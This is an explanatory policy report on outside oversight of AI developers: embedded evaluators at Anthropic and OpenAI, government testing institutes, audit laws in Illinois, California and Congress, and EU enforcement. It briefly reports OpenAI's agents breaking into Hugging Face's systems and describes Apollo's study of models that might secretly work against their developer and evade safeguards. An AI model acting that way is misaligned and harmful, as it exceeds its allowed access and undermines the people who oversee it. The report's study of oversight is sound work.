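Earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which made outside oversight an urgent topic. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access".

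Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that METR staff had begun to receive employee-level access. Six of them have offices, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment. The evaluators normally have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture.

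Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, with internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. METR's embedded team works separately from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, who can't see its work.

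METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories the two defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. METR had much weaker rights when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI.

Anthropic seems to have made concessions to reach this agreement. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

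Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic has set up two lower tiers for other evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is working under these terms to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.

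Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. If Anthropic and METR disagreed over a damaging report, METR could publish its account but, unlike a regulator, couldn't force Anthropic to maintain its access.

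### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Among them, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.

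The fourth, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models to help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though it will also publish some findings. This work may be useful, but it is closer to technical assistance than to an audit.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI will supply relevant code, data and training results, and let Apollo query versions of models saved during training, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material that is technically impractical to share, poses a security risk or would expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold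 material merely because it could look bad.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the two public reports, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

The rules on talking to staff are more restrictive. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). So an employee can't easily report a problem through Apollo without the company knowing.

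Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by thezvi, Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend during training. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in monitoring records covered by its agreed access. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI to confirm the statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

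OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. Formal confirmation also makes the company responsible for the statement. But employees are most useful to an auditor when they describe things that aren't recorded, and Apollo can't confirm those statements without OpenAI.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for Transluce's six weeks of access, which were due to start in early December. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

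The table compares the embedded arrangements whose terms are best known.

| Evaluator and developer | Team and period | Material that can stay out of public reports | Can the evaluator publicly discuss redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two people for three weeks | Sensitive information | Not independently |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Yes |
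| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Confidential information, and staff statements that neither OpenAI nor independent evidence confirms | Yes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team OpenAI approves, for six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Yes, if they meaningfully affect its conclusions |

OpenAI's new agreements are more open than its summer pilot but fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the four assessors can read Slack, where employees message one another, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. According to thezvi, none of the assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. METR will choose its own priorities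 within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. It already plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027, with broader access. A short pilot is a reasonable way to find security problems before giving outsiders full access, but a company can also use a series of pilots to postpone that access indefinitely. Whether OpenAI widens the scope next year will show more about its intentions than the terms of the first round do.

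### The dismissed researchers

Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, and recent dismissals at OpenAI may discourage employees from helping. The company fired three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the attack.

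According to thezvi, the stated reason was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. That could be a legitimate reason for dismissal. Developers worry that evaluators will pass secrets to competitors, and they would struggle to give outsiders access to their systems if their own employees ignored the rules on what to share.

The researchers think OpenAI is retreating from its promise. Another of them, Mikita Balesni, says outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week he left. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak calls the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to abandon quietly.

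Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. But the dismissals give the remaining employees a reason to say as little as possible to an evaluator. OpenAI could make them less afraid to talk by stating in advance what employees may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

### Donations, fees and pooled funds

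METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It relies on donations, so it doesn't lose a fee if it criticises a developer. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* notes that companies have given it computing credits for evaluation research, which are worth money but which METR can hardly treat as profit.

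Relying on donations doesn't remove every doubt about an evaluator's independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even an evaluator that takes no fees needs access, which a developer can refuse to renew. METR's work at Anthropic would probably score below 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's 0-to-3 scale for independence, because Anthropic chose METR and METR has no legal right to be there.

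Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot either, although OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and office space. Goodfire has a different possible conflict of interest. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence that it values its independence, but an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that may want to buy it.

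Anthropic directly pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Under a partnership announced on 18 September, Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. By October, however, Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

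Accenture and Anthropic already did a lot of business together. In December 2025 they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's Claude models, and agreed to invest jointly in a centre inside Accenture for designing new AI products (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture also advertises Cyber.AI, a cybersecurity product it launched with Anthropic.

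On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. One of its conditions is that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies that develop advanced AI. Accenture appears not to meet it. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but a report that Claude is unsafe could make it harder for Accenture to sell Claude to its clients. The people at Faculty who manage the Anthropic work may have much more at stake than Accenture as a whole, just as the Andersen partners who handled Enron had more at stake than their firm.

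Accenture also has experience that a small non-profit lacks, particularly with how businesses use AI, and it can hire many people quickly. The agreement isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can use other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. This makes Accenture less dependent on one client, but it still depends on the AI industry. It announced a commercial partnership with OpenAI days before its 2025 deal with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

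Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". The industry could probably afford a large pool. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, for a combined average of at least $400 million a year, which is more than the PCAOB's 2026 budget.

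As with the polluting plants in Gujarat, pooling the money would not be enough if developers still chose their own evaluators. An outside body could choose them instead, but it would currently have few candidates, and METR already has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A fund could therefore pay to train more evaluators and let a body outside the industry choose among them. That would also address the concern of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

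### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test AI models at public expense. Developers don't choose or pay their staff. Both institutes have worked under voluntary agreements, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes. The American centre tests OpenAI's models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

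The two institutes published their first joint test in November 2024, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the institutes tested its biological, cyber and software abilities before release and tried to get past its safeguards. The model completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. The institutes also got it to give answers it should have withheld, so the public saw worse results than a company might have chosen to advertise.

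But a voluntary agreement lets the developer decide which model to submit for testing, when to submit it and how much internal information to share. If the developer dislikes what an institute publishes, it can cooperate less next time. A drug company has much less freedom with the FDA, because it can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it.

When the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it could not properly test the final safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the final version blocked all verified, high-severity ways of getting cyberattack help from the model. That may well be true, but the institute, a government body with the expertise to check it, didn't get the chance.

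A useful agreement would therefore require the developer to give the institute the final version early enough to test, and let the institute say publicly if that doesn't happen. Suppose the institute finds a way past the safeguards on Monday, the developer changes them on Wednesday and releases the model on Friday. The institute has two days to repeat its attacks and look for weaknesses the change introduced. Under a voluntary agreement it can't make the developer wait, though it can report afterwards that it ran out of time.

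## Who judges whether an AI developer complies

An evaluator such as METR can report that a developer's safeguards are weak, but it can't rule that the developer has broken the law or must withdraw a model. Someone else has to make that judgement, which may be about whether the developer kept its promises or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

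The developer in the earlier example promised to run the 200 virus questions before every release and to add safeguards if a model scored 60% or more. It is behind schedule, so in March 2028 it releases one model without running the test. The model would have scored 65%. The table lists five current or proposed arrangements for judging whether such a developer complies.

| Arrangement | Judge | Status | What the judge decides | Power to stop a release |
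|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | A committee of the developer's board | Voluntary | Whether the company has fixed the problems its auditors found | Only what the board gives it |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Law, with audits from 2028 | Whether the developer kept its promises and met its reporting duties | None |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A state-registered auditor, if the developer wants one | Law, with detailed rules due in 2027 | Whatever the audit covers | None |
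| FRONTIER Act | A federally licensed verifier and a separate auditor | Bill in Congress | Verifier: whether the framework is adequate. Auditor: whether the developer followed it | Only the Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Law, with enforcement since August 2026 | Whether the developer complied and whether the risk is too high | Can restrict or withdraw a model |

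### A committee of the developer's own board

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. It describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives both sets of reports and makes sure management fixes the problems.

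The accord creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency, according to National Law Review, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no qualifications for the outside auditor, doesn't require companies to publish the reports, and doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious finding. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord suggests that governments might eventually turn the four layers into law.

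The internal team is most likely to notice the skipped test before the model's release, because it works at the company every day. If it told the directors in time, they could delay the launch sooner than any outside judge could. But directors answer to shareholders, who may lose money from a delay, and the public might never learn that the directors had allowed the launch despite the warning. Directors who misjudge the risk could lose their seats or face a shareholder lawsuit, but the accord adds no further consequences.

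### An auditor the developer hires

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of advanced AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It covers developers of the same size as California's SB 53 does, and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed it. Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

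Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires an auditor every year to check whether it has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following its own safety framework. The auditor must describe any material deviation and the reasons for it, assess the developer's internal controls, and sign the report. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

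The Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. An auditor therefore can't own shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether the rule would exclude a firm like Accenture, which helps its own clients use Anthropic's models. The Act doesn't specifically ban consulting or limit how many years an auditor can stay, whereas the EU's rules for online platforms restrict both.

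The rule on qualifications is even less detailed. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. James and Chase Malackowski object in The Korea Times that no licence, registry or disciplinary board backs these requirements. They argue that large accounting firms know how to audit a company but still have to build AI expertise into their methods, while AI evaluators have the expertise but test models instead of certifying compliance. The two run an AI assurance company and would gain from a more formal profession, but the text of the Act supports their objection. Their claim that the Act forbids auditors with research ties to a developer is less convincing, since it mentions only financial interests.

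An Illinois auditor would ask for the virus test results and find none. It would probably report a material deviation, though it might decide that running 39 of 40 promised tests was substantial compliance. If the developer released the model just after an audit, the next report could be about a year away. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the Act doesn't require the auditor or the developer to run the missing test, so the 65% could remain unknown.

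The developer's safety staff would know about the skipped test. The Act protects them if they report a violation to state or federal officials or to certain people inside the company, but the outside auditor isn't on that list. An employee who tells the auditor about the test may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general.

An auditor who overlooked the missing test could lose clients, but the Act contains no penalty for bad auditing. A developer that hired no auditor at all would risk a fine of only $1 million for the first violation, about the lowest price Brundage and colleagues estimate for a level 2 audit. The first fine alone therefore gives a developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit, though repeat fines and bad publicity would make skipping audits a poor long-term plan.

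### Approved auditors without a duty to be audited

California took nearly the opposite approach. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one.

California's *AB 1405* creates a public registry of AI auditors, according to CalMatters (2026). From 2029, only registered auditors may check the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. They may not seek a job with the company during the audit or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not evaluate their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years, according to Mondaq. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. To register, auditors mainly have to describe their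 services, credentials and procedures, so registration is weak evidence of competence.

The other law offers auditors a higher, optional status, which is a form of accreditation. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) lets a state agency designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations, or verifiers. The agency must consider whether an applicant employs enough experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay verifiers at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, for example over a false report, a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity.

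Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to work faster. It must now publish the criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 instead of January 2028. The registry should also open in 2027 instead of 2029, although Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline.

The same order called for recommendations, developed with national experts, by 16 November 2026. They were to cover whether verifiers should work inside advanced AI developers' offices and check the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments. They were also to cover a government-verified "kill switch" for advanced models and the reporting of more incidents in which a developer loses control of a model. California could therefore still move from approving auditors to requiring audits.

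For now, the developer that skipped its test could choose not to hire an auditor. SB 813 gives it one reason to hire one. If someone sues over harm from a model, the developer's having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which may offer some protection, according to Mondaq. But an audit report that recorded the skipped test could also help the person suing, which gives the developer a reason to avoid an audit. California could still fine the developer for breaking its own framework if officials found out about the skipped test.

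A developer could combine the two states' systems by hiring a California-designated verifier to do the audit Illinois requires. Other states are still experimenting. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists a Connecticut pilot with up to five verifiers, a Virginia study of whether verifiers would be useful, and an Ohio bill for a voluntary licence.

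### Verifiers with a federal licence

Under the FRONTIER Act, one private body would judge whether a developer's promises are good enough, and a second would judge whether the developer kept them. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It is based on part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

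An under secretary of commerce would license and oversee the verifiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The verifiers would assess "very large" developers, a smaller group than Illinois covers, and Kalkar and colleagues report that assessments would take place every six months. According to Policy Gradients, a publication that supports the bill, the licensed verifier would decide whether a developer's framework, if followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk, and a separate auditor would certify whether the developer had followed it.

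The verifier could therefore approve the framework in the example, because testing every model is a good promise, while the auditor reported that the developer had broken that promise. If the framework had let models answer 95% of the virus questions before the developer had to add safeguards, the auditor might have found perfect compliance, but the verifier should have objected. Illinois has only the auditor, so a developer there could set the limit at 95% and pass the audit.

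The bill lets the verifiers define "adequately" under licensing criteria from the Commerce Department. They can then update their tests without waiting for Congress, but they also write much of the standard, and two verifiers could set different thresholds. Auditors of online platforms had similar trouble deciding whether a platform's measures against systemic risks were reasonable.

Neither the verifier nor the auditor could stop a release. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, but a skipped test wouldn't prove that such a risk existed. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes private verification, welcomed the bill but asked that the government be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Without such powers, a bad assessment might have little immediate effect.

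The fines could be much larger than in Illinois. A developer that broke the rules on transparency and incident reporting would face up to $1 million per violation per day, so one that filed a report 90 days late could be fined up to $90 million. A verifier whose work proved unreliable could lose its licence.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs the House's AI caucus, called for a committee vote in September, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The bill would override state laws that put new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports. These would probably include the Illinois audit requirement, so the bill would strengthen oversight only if the federal system worked at least as well in practice.

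### The European Commission

The European Commission can judge both compliance and risk itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the developer withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

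The developer in the example would face a greater risk from the AI Office than from the other judges. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to test them, regardless of what the developers commit to in their frameworks. The AI Office could ask for the missing results, test the model on the 200 questions, find that it scores 65%, and require safeguards. But the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, so the model could already be on sale during the investigation.

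The AI Office also needs enough expertise to run such a test. It has hired METR to help with methods for assessing loss-of-control risk, under one of five contracts for outside help with systemic risks, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). METR also works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so the same small organisation collects evidence about the companies and helps the office that judges them.

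At the start of December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. Its record with online platforms suggests that a formal decision could take a long time. It fined X two years after opening its investigation. Schwab and colleagues also cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against the leading AI developers politically fragile. The United States could object if the Commission ordered an American company to withdraw its best model.

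If the Commission wrongly fines a developer, the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or reduce it. If the Commission wrongly fails to act against a dangerous model, people harmed by the model would find it much harder to win a case against the Commission. The Commission therefore has a stronger legal reason to avoid acting too soon than to avoid acting too late, although a disaster would damage it politically.

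### Self-assessment in twenty jurisdictions

Few other governments have given themselves such powers. Schwab and colleagues examined rules and policies in 20 jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and Brazil. Eleven have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has no legal mandate to test a company's models or make the company change them.

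The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, spread over 16 of the jurisdictions.

| Provisions that | Number | Share of 136 |
|---|---|---|
| Provide for self-assessment | 90 | 66% |
| Allow an independent third party | 30 | 22% |
| Are in binding law | 6 | 4% |

The groups overlap because some provisions let a company choose between checking itself and hiring an outsider. Only two of the six binding provisions, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law, apply to the company that built the model. Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya had drafted bills with similar duties but had not passed them by the end of July 2026.

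The 66% is a share of provisions, so it doesn't mean that companies carry out two-thirds of all AI tests themselves. A government with many weak guidelines also counts for more than one with a single strong law. Australia alone has 25 of the provisions, 13 of them from the state of New South Wales. The count of binding laws may understate the pressure on companies in some places. A Japanese interviewee told the researchers that people who receive a ministry's guidance take it to mean "obey".

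Most of the government provisions that ask for a test name a type of test without giving a threshold, benchmark or condition for failure. A company that checks itself under these provisions can choose both the specific test and the pass mark. Only two provisions in the survey call for tests of how much a model adds to what its user could already do, which is what a government would most want to know about the virus questions.

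### The argument over competing verifiers

Licensed verifiers appeal to governments that want outside judgement but lack the staff to provide it. *Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, points to a shortage of technical skill in legislatures and regulators and proposes getting that skill from private regulators. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would remove those that missed its targets.

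Fathom's version has the same division between public goals and private methods. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology but a competitive market of verifiers can. *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, by the policy analyst Scholl, quotes an article in which Freedman also claims that verifiers could "insulate the facts" from political decisions. According to Scholl, developers would join voluntarily and get partial protection from some lawsuits in return. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, wouldn't let very large developers opt out.

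Scholl mainly objects that verifiers would compete to please the companies that hire them. The government recognised credit rating agencies before 2008 too, but banks could take their business to a more generous agency. A verifier that does more than the government's minimum takes more of its client's time and money, so Scholl expects verifiers to offer the minimum as quickly and cheaply as possible. He also doubts that customers would push for strictness. House buyers want a house to meet the fire code because they could lose it in a fire, but a company buying an AI model may prefer one with fewer safeguards, since strangers would bear much of the harm from a disaster.

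He also argues that punishment would come too late and be too small. The rating agencies earned fees for years before their mistakes became obvious. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, its accountants paid a fine of only $745,000. Fathom's plan also gives the verifier no power to impose meaningful penalties on a developer, which Scholl says the private regulator would have under Hadfield and Clark's plan. The verifier's only real threat is to drop the client and lose the income.

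Fathom responds to the charge of leniency by pointing out that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate. As with other auditors, that threat deters leniency only if bad work is likely to be discovered, so the government would have to repeat some assessments instead of waiting for a disaster. Other verifiers would also have to be able to take over the work. If three verifiers between them assessed every very large developer twice a year and one lost its licence, the other two would have to do 50% more work. A government might then hesitate to punish a large verifier, as governments have hesitated to put large accounting firms out of business.

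Paying verifiers from a common fund would address the conflict of interest more directly. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool the money, and Kalkar and colleagues also consider ways to separate the payer from the evaluator. Evaluators appear to face this conflict even without formal verifiers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both of the state's auditor laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

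Scholl recognises that random assignment could stop companies from shopping for a lenient verifier, but he thinks it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. The Gujarat experiment offers a partial answer, since the researchers assigned auditors at random but paid the most accurate ones more. A government could do something similar for AI by secretly planting a dangerous ability in a model and paying more to the verifiers that found it. This would reward skill at testing models, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether a framework is "adequate", because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

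Scholl is also right that private verifiers can't keep AI safety out of politics. He points to vaccines, which are still politically contested although they are safe. But public inspectors have the same problem, as the president's dismissal of a nuclear commissioner in 2025 showed. Kalkar and colleagues propose a more modest division of labour, in which lawmakers decide which risks need independent checks and verifiers only apply the criteria. A verifier's approval would cover one version of a system in a defined use. A company might therefore need a new check before it used a model to screen job applicants, even if it had already used the same model to draft emails without problems.

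A legal requirement could still produce shallow checks. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary tests that companies stage to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. Both problems are plausible, and preventing either depends on what the law requires. A company can buy a superficial report if the law demands only a signed one. Such a report becomes riskier for both the company and the verifier if the law also gives the verifier access to unreleased models and lets a public body repeat the tests.
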